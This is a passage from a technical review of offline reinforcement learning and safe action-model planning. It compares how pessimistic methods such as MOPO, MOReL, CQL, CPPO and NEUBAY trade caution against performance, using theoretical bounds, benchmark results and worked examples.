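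GELATO had a higher average return than MOPO on seven of nine D4RL datasets. It scored 1,269 to MOPO's 518 on data from a partly trained walker, but 2,560 to MOPO's 4,114 on random half-cheetah data. Tennenholtz and Mannor report a clearer advantage over standard uncertainty measures in simulated driving, although their distance measure took about five times as long to compute as the model's predicted variance.

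This is indirect evidence about calibration, because the experiments compare final returns and don't check each penalty against the true model error. The MOPO scores come from the original paper, whose penalty is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. The D4RL comparison therefore doesn't test the disagreement between networks that MOReL uses.

### The α that CQL's theorem requires

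CQL needs no error estimate for individual pairs, but its lower bound depends on a suitable α. At every logged state, the theorem requires

α > C·R / ((1−γ) · √n · χ²)

where n is the number of visits to the state, χ² measures how far the policy departs from the behavior policy there, and C depends on the randomness of the environment and the required confidence. With C = R = 1, γ = 0.99 and χ² = 2.25, as in the earlier two-action example, a state with 10,000 visits requires an α of 0.44. A state with one visit requires 44. Because CQL uses the same α everywhere, one rarely visited state can raise the requirement a hundredfold for all the others. In a continuous state space, hardly any state occurs twice.

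Kumar and colleagues don't set α by this formula. Their program adjusts it automatically during training on continuous tasks and uses fixed values on discrete ones. The theorem gives a sufficient value, so a smaller one may also work. A smaller one apparently did work in their hopper experiments, where CQL's estimates stayed below the real returns. A user with a new dataset would have to run the policy to compare the estimates with real returns.

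### Coverage by a single good policy

Theorists have worked out what pessimism achieves in simpler settings, where a learner can compute a valid error bound from the log. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) study tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and split a learned policy's loss into three parts: how much the Q-function overestimates along the learned policy's path, how much it underestimates along the optimal policy's path, and any failure to choose the action with the highest estimate.

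Overestimation is the hardest part to control, because the learner chooses its policy using the same data that produced the errors. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, and it is essentially the optimizer's curse. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) from every Q-value. If Γ is at least as large as the error in the value target everywhere, no Q-value exceeds its correct target, and the loss is at most

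2 · E[Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H]

where the expectation follows the optimal policy's path in the real environment. The factor 2 appears for the same reason as in MOPO's bound. If the optimal path has three steps with penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is at most 0.8, however uncertain the learner is about everything else.

This guarantee resembles those for MOReL and MOPO, but Jin and colleagues also construct a valid Γ for linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The penalty is larger for feature combinations that are rarer in the log. If the log covers the optimal path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of trajectories. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The guarantee holds however the logged actions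 were chosen, even adversarially, as long as the outcomes came from the real process.

For processes with finitely many states and actions, counting visits is enough. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes a version with the penalty

Γ = C · H · log(HSA/δ) / √n

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, C is a constant, and n counts how often the action occurs in that state at that step. With C = 1, 20 steps, 1,000 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.1, the penalty is about 290/√n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 20, and the penalty stays above 20 until n reaches about 210. Penalties with proofs can thus be too large to be useful on small logs, while the ensemble penalties that work in practice have no proof.

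Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, avoid the need for an error bound at each pair. Their method, CPPO, first finds the model in a given class that fits the log best. It keeps every model in the class whose predictions on the logged pairs are close enough to that model's on average, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over the models it kept. If the class contains the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

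J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c/(1−γ)² · √(C_π · ln(c′M/δ) / n)

M is the number of models in the class, n is the number of logged transitions, and c and c′ are constants. The coverage coefficient C_π is at most the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits the pair to how often it appears in the log.

The real return of π̂ is at least its worst-case return, which is at least the worst-case return of π because CPPO chose π̂ over π. The loss relative to π is therefore at most the gap between π's real and worst-case returns, and this gap depends only on how well the log covers π.

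As with MOReL, the bound doesn't depend on how well the log covers the learned policy, so the log only needs to cover one good policy. Uehara and Sun list a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) for finite decision processes that also requires coverage of only one comparison policy.

If an expert contributed a tenth of the log and novices the rest, C_π for the expert's policy is at most 10. The bound is then at most about 3.2 times as large as for a log of the same size from the expert alone. A log ten times as large offsets this increase, but it doesn't reduce CQL's χ² for copying the expert.

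SAM searches for plans that work in every action model consistent with the log, so it resembles CPPO with no tolerance for prediction errors. Both assume that the true model is in their model class, which is false for the unrecorded gate and the hybrid truck. SAM needs data in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted rate of failing to find a plan. CPPO needs data in proportion to 1/ε² for a loss of ε, because a single random outcome rarely rules out a model.

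CPPO can also benefit from the kind of structure that symbolic models use. Uehara and Sun prove that if the state consists of separate variables that each depend on only a few others, the guarantee requires coverage of these small groups of variables instead of whole states. A log can then support a policy that reaches new combinations of familiar parts.

The theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find the policy with the best worst-case performance. To make the computation easier, Uehara and Sun also propose a Bayesian method that repeatedly draws a plausible model and slightly improves the policy in that model. This method needs no explicit penalty, but its guarantee holds only on average over environments drawn from the learner's prior, so the policy may still perform poorly in a particular environment.

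## What caution costs

All of these guarantees lose most of their value when the log doesn't cover what a good plan or policy would do. A safe planner then finds no plan, and an offline learner returns a policy that may be far worse than the best one.

### A refusal or a weaker policy

Suppose the truck's first logged trajectory is the only data. The package is now at A, next to the truck, and the goal is to deliver it to C. SAM's model has no action for picking up the package at A, so the planner finds no plan and the truck stays where it is.

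An offline learner trained on the same log still chooses an action. If MOReL's detector works, every action in this unfamiliar state leads to HALT, so the choice between them is arbitrary. CQL's caution favors logged actions even where repeating them is pointless, so a CQL policy would probably drive to B, as the truck did in the log, and then try to pick up a package that isn't there.

The loss is harder to notice when the policy is merely mediocre. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on a simulator of HIV treatment, where the policy sets the doses of two drugs. The log came from the first 200,000 steps of a learner that was free to experiment. The log's average episode scored 6,747 and its best scored 15,986. MOPO's policy averaged 13,485, twice the log's average. But a learner that could experiment reached 25,716, and someone with only the log could not have known that a much better treatment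 existed.

MOReL also returned a policy even when its training data came from random behavior and the policy scored much lower. The user's only warning would have been a lower return in the pessimistic Markov decision process.

A refusal is more useful if someone can act on it, as when a dispatcher sends another truck or a doctor takes over a treatment. It can also show which data are missing. In the example, one logged delivery from A would give the planner everything it needs. Where nobody can take over, a refusal is a failure, and a mediocre policy may be better than none. A robot in mid-stride can't wait for a proof, because it may fall if its motors get no command.

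### A loss that no offline learner can avoid

A simple example helps show whether a better algorithm could avoid both the refusal and the weaker policy. A building has a rewarding room, where every step earns 1, and a hallway with two closed doors. One door leads to the rewarding room and the other to an empty room with no way out. Four in five episodes start in the rewarding room. The rest start in the hallway, where the behavior policy always waited.

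With γ = 0.99, opening the right door is worth 99. The log doesn't show which door that is, so any policy learned from it opens the right door at most half the time in some building consistent with the log. The average loss there is at least 0.2 · 99/2 = 9.9, out of a possible return of about 100, even though the unlogged action makes up only 0.2 percent of the optimal policy's discounted visits.

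Kidambi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For γ of at least 0.95 and a small enough ε, there is an environment in which the optimal policy makes at most a share ε of its discounted visits to state-action pairs missing from the log, and every policy learned from that log loses at least

R/(4(1−γ)²) · ε / ln(1/(1−γ))

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.002, this is about 1.1. MOReL's guarantee allows a loss of up to 40 in that case, even with unlimited data from the same behavior policy. The two formulas differ by a factor of 8 ln(1/(1−γ)), so in the worst case no other offline method can improve on MOReL's bound by more than this factor, about 37 here. The two doors reduce it to about 4.

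For γ = 0.99, the proof uses a corridor of 47 states with the only reward at the far end. In each state, one of three actions leads forward and the others lead back. The log contains only the first step forward, one step back and the reward at the end. By the paper's calculation, an agent that has to guess takes at least 10,000 steps on average to reach the end, and by then discounting has reduced the reward to almost nothing.

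This argument relies on the paper's definition of a policy as choosing its action from the current state alone. A policy with memory could rule out every action that had already led back. If each wrong action sends it back only one state, such a policy gets through in at most 224 steps. Memory doesn't help with the two doors, because the first mistake there cannot be undone.

SAM's approximate completeness doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it assumes that the logged trajectories solve problems from the same distribution as the new ones. Such a log would include someone opening the right door. If the log contains only waiting, a planner using SAM's model would return no plan for the 20 percent of problems that start in the hallway and would solve the rest. A policy that picked a door at random would succeed in 90 percent of episodes and get trapped in the other 10 percent. Returning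 no plan is better if a failure does more harm than a success does good.

### New goals

The data may also be inadequate because the task has changed. A company may have years of records of deliveries to C but now want deliveries to A. Juba and Stern doubt that offline reinforcement learning handles this well. It usually learns one policy for one reward function, while a planner receives a new goal with each problem. They write that the offline methods "simply charge a penalty for uncertainty", which poorly suits goals that a plan either reaches or misses. They also ask how and when anyone could guarantee that the learned model transfers to other goals.

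A per-step penalty can make the optimizer choose standing still over a plan that would always have worked. Suppose the plan reaches its goal on the twentieth step and earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.83 and a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 1.82, so the plan scores about −1. Standing still in a familiar state scores about 0. The ANYmal robot behaved much like this when the penalty weight was high. SAM+ instead lowers the plan's estimated probability of success, which cannot fall below 0, so a plan with any guaranteed chance of success scores higher than doing nothing.

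The complaint doesn't apply to every form of pessimism, though. If a task has only rewards of 0 and 1, no state is worth less than 0, so MOReL's HALT state can give 0 per step instead of a negative reward. A policy's pessimistic return then counts only the runs that reach the goal without taking an unknown action, and discounts later arrivals more. SAM's planner evaluates plans the same way, but without discounting.

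MOPO's guarantee extends to new tasks because its theorem holds for any known reward function. The error estimate u concerns only the dynamics, so when the reward changes, one can keep the model and the estimate, rescale λ to the size of the new rewards, and optimize a new policy. That policy's return again falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the penalty the best policy would accumulate on the new task. This bound is useful if the old data cover what the new task requires, and nearly useless otherwise.

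Juba and Stern's guarantees have a similar limit. For a new kind of goal, any plan that a planner finds using SAM can be trusted, but no theorem shows that the planner will find one.

### A cheetah that had to jump

Yu and colleagues tested transfer directly in 2020 by changing the reward after collecting the data. They trained a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant to run forward, logged everything the robots did during a million steps of training, and then recalculated the logged rewards for a new task. The cheetah's new task was jumping, with an extra reward of 15 times its gain in height, and the COMBO paper later reused it. The ant's new reward was its speed in a direction 30 degrees from the one it had learned to run in.

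| | Jumping cheetah | Ant at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Average logged episode | −1,023 | 867 |
| Best logged episode | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| BRAC-v | 871 | 2,333 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| MOPO, penalty based on disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| MOPO without a penalty | −981 | 19 |

Staying close to logged behavior hurts performance when a new task requires different behavior. BRAC-v penalizes a policy for departing from the logged behavior, and on the jumping task it scored less than half as much as the best logged episode. MOPO scored more than twice as much as that episode.

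Removing the uncertainty penalty altogether gave even worse results on the new tasks. The cheetah's score varied enormously between runs, with a standard deviation of 5,625, and the ant earned almost nothing. On the half-cheetah's original running task, the penalty had barely changed the average score. The penalty probably matters more on a new task because the policy enters regions where the model is less accurate and there are more errors to exploit.

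It worked only up to a point. When the researchers turned the ant's target direction further from the logged one, MOPO fell behind the best logged episode:

| Target direction | MOPO | Best logged episode | Average logged episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 2,531 | 2,312 | 867 |
| 45 degrees | 2,571 | 3,169 | 1,106 |
| 60 degrees | 841 | 1,954 | 847 |
| 90 degrees | −503 | 839 | −902 |

At 60 degrees, the learned policy did no better than an average episode from a log unrelated to the task, but the optimizer still returned the policy. Both tasks also give a reward on every step, so these results are enough to answer the question about transfer but not the one about goals that a plan either reaches or misses.

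### Planning in unfamiliar mazes

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested goals of that second kind in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained six methods on logs without rewards, then evaluated them on reaching given places. Five were model-free reinforcement learning methods, which learn a policy without a dynamics model. The sixth, PLDM, learns a latent dynamics model, which compresses each observation into a short vector and predicts how actions change that vector. PLDM then searches for actions whose predicted results come close to the goal's vector.

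PLDM is cautious too. It trains several predictors and chooses the actions that minimize

distance to the goal + β · disagreement between the predictors

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In form this is close to MOPO, except that PLDM plans anew for each goal instead of training a policy.

All six methods did well when they had plenty of data from the environment they were tested in. In a single fixed maze, each reached the goal at least 97 percent of the time. When Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on five mazes and tested them in new ones, PLDM succeeded about 99 percent of the time, while the others mostly failed and got worse as the mazes became less familiar. PLDM also needed the least data, reaching almost 80 percent success with a few thousand logged transitions in a simpler two-room environment.

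The researchers then changed the task from reaching a place to escaping from a pursuer. PLDM needed no retraining, since reversing the sign of the distance term was enough. It stayed farther from the pursuer than HILP, the only other method in this test. The other four methods can only move toward a given state, so they could not attempt the task.

When no logged trajectory passed through the door between the two rooms, HILP still reached every goal. PLDM's success rate fell from 97.8 to 34.4 percent, and the other four methods succeeded between 8 and 26 percent of the time. HILP learns a representation in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps from one to the other, and it trains a policy to move in any direction within that representation.

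When the log contains no doorway crossings, whether a planner using SAM could cross would depend on how someone had described the domain. If "go through the door" is a separate action, the planner won't use it because it never appears in the log. If the domain has one lifted action for moving between connected squares, and the states record which squares are connected, the planner can cross the doorway as easily as any other square. PLDM attempted the crossing despite the gap in its data and failed in about two thirds of its attempts.

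Replanning also takes time. PLDM took 16.0 seconds to complete a 200-step episode in the two rooms when it replanned at every step, while one of the trained policies took 3.6 seconds. Replanning at every fourth step cut PLDM's time to 4.8 seconds and kept 95 percent of its success rate.

These results support keeping a learner's knowledge of actions separate from its goals, as symbolic planning has always done. The six methods did not include MOPO, MOReL or CQL, so the results do not test those algorithms. All the tasks involved navigation with deterministic dynamics, and Sobal and colleagues caution that they left out robotic manipulation.

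### Averaging over plausible models

Other researchers question whether a learner should plan for the worst at all. Ni and colleagues replace the worst case over all plausible models with an average:

max over π of the average over m of J(π, m)

NEUBAY approximates this average with its 100 models. The average is never lower than the worst case, so this objective is less pessimistic for every policy. It also rewards policies that learn, while running, which model is most accurate.

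Pessimism can make a learner miss a better option, as a slot machine with two arms shows. The first arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the log contains only pulls of that arm, so nothing is known about the second. In one experiment with this setup, the ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times as large for the second arm as for the first. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty therefore always pulls the first arm. Over 100 pulls, it earns 50 on average, however good the second arm is.

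A policy with memory can do better. Suppose it pulls the unknown arm ten times and stays with it only if it pays at least six times:

| Payout rate of the unknown arm | Always the logged arm | Ten test pulls first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 79 |
| Any rate from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 50 | 60 |

Testing the unknown arm loses about 3 when that arm is bad and gains about 29 when it is good. Averaging would gain nothing here without memory, because each arm gives a reward half the time on average. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained agents, which did slightly worse than the cautious ones when the second arm was worse and clearly better when it was better. They conclude that averaging helps most when the log contains mainly poor behavior.

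In simulated robot tasks, unlike in the slot machine example, dropping the penalty leaves nothing to limit inflated value estimates, including those for edge-of-reach states. NEUBAY reduces their influence by using long imagined trajectories. With γ = 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a trajectory has a weight of 53 percent after 64 steps and 0.6 percent after 512.

Long trajectories are only useful if the model stays accurate. NEUBAY cuts trajectories off where its models disagree too much. It also normalizes the signals inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without normalization, predictions for the half-cheetah began to diverge after about ten steps. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile trajectory length was between 64 and 512 steps. Each trajectory uses a single model throughout, so the policy can learn to infer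 which environment it is in.

### Where averaging wins and where it loses

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and grouped them by the quality of the logged behavior and by how much of the environment it covered.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

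It set a new best average on 7 datasets, but only 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. The score rose from 74.1 to 91.3 on a task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, one of the largest improvements, and from 27.9 to 34.1 on walker data from a random policy.

Cautious methods still had higher averages. The best of them scored 73.3 on the NeoRL locomotion tasks, where the logged policies vary little, compared with NEUBAY's 64.7. On the robotic hand tasks, the best cautious model-based method scored 28.1 and NEUBAY 21.1. In the ant mazes, the gap was 64.9 to 28.8. Picking the best of a dozen methods for each group of tasks somewhat overstates the cautious methods' advantage, because of the optimizer's curse. This could explain a few points, but hardly the gap in the mazes.

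Narrow data are a problem for averaging because the ensemble has to represent every possibility the log doesn't rule out. If all 100 models share a mistake, their average contains it too, and NEUBAY has no penalty to keep the policy away from it. Adding one helped on some datasets, raising the score from 20.8 to 35.9 on pen data from human demonstrations and from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper data from a random policy. But the best penalty size differed each time, and heavy penalties significantly worsened the results on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. In the four ant mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty cut its average score from 43.2 to 5.0, so more caution doesn't always help when data are narrow.

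The evidence that memory matters is also mixed. A version of NEUBAY given only the current state averaged 75.8 instead of 80.1 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, and 1.3 instead of 43.2 in those four mazes. But on the NeoRL tasks it scored slightly higher than the full version, 66.8 to 64.7. Adapting at run time therefore explains only part of NEUBAY's results. The long trajectories seem to matter more, since shortening them ruined performance on many datasets.

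### What it takes to learn by trying

An adaptive policy must first try something uncertain. In the slot machine example, a bad pull loses at most half a point and doesn't make later pulls any worse. The symbolic setting that Stern and Juba describe doesn't allow such trials, because their drug-delivering robot may not get a second attempt in which to use what it learned from a failed action.

Averaging also lets likely gains offset a rare disaster. The ten test pulls raise the expected total by about 10 when all payout rates are equally likely. If one machine in a hundred had a second arm that destroyed something worth 500, the expected damage would be 5, and testing would still look worthwhile. A worst-case learner and SAM would both leave the arm alone. Someone who considers the damage unacceptable however unlikely it is needs a constraint, because a lower average won't rule it out. Ni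 and colleagues accept much of this point. They recommend NEUBAY where adaptation at run time is possible and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

The choice depends on whether a failure is visible and reversible. When it is both, even symbolic planners can experiment. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) introduced NOAM, which first looks for a plan with a safe model and turns to an optimistic one only if it finds none. They assume that an inapplicable action leaves the state unchanged and that the agent notices the failure, so a wrong guess wastes little more than a step. Under these assumptions, the agent has reason to collect data by trying actions the safe model rules out, but when they don't hold, as with the two doors, it must avoid those actions.

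### Results from different tasks

The experiments behind SAM and those behind MOPO, MOReL, CQL and NEUBAY can't show how much each kind of caution reduces performance on the same task. Juba, Stern, Mordoch and their colleagues tested safe action models on planning domains such as Parking, Depots and Zenotravel, and counted solved problems and inapplicable plans. The reinforcement learning papers used simulated robots and mazes, and mostly reported average returns. We therefore can't compare a model that solves 75 percent of the Zenotravel problems with a policy that scores 80 on D4RL.

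The closest comparison is between PlanMiner and the numeric versions of SAM. SAM's safety left some solvable problems unsolved in several domains but ruled out inapplicable plans.

A fair test of SAM against offline reinforcement learning would need a task whose states can be recorded both as facts and as numbers, such as delivery or assembly. Both learners would get the same log, and neither could use trial runs to choose its settings. The results should list solved, refused and failed problems separately, because the ranking can depend on which of these is counted. In the building with two doors, the planner solves 80 percent of problems and refuses the rest, while the guessing policy solves 90 percent and fails on the rest, so the policy has both more successes and more failures.
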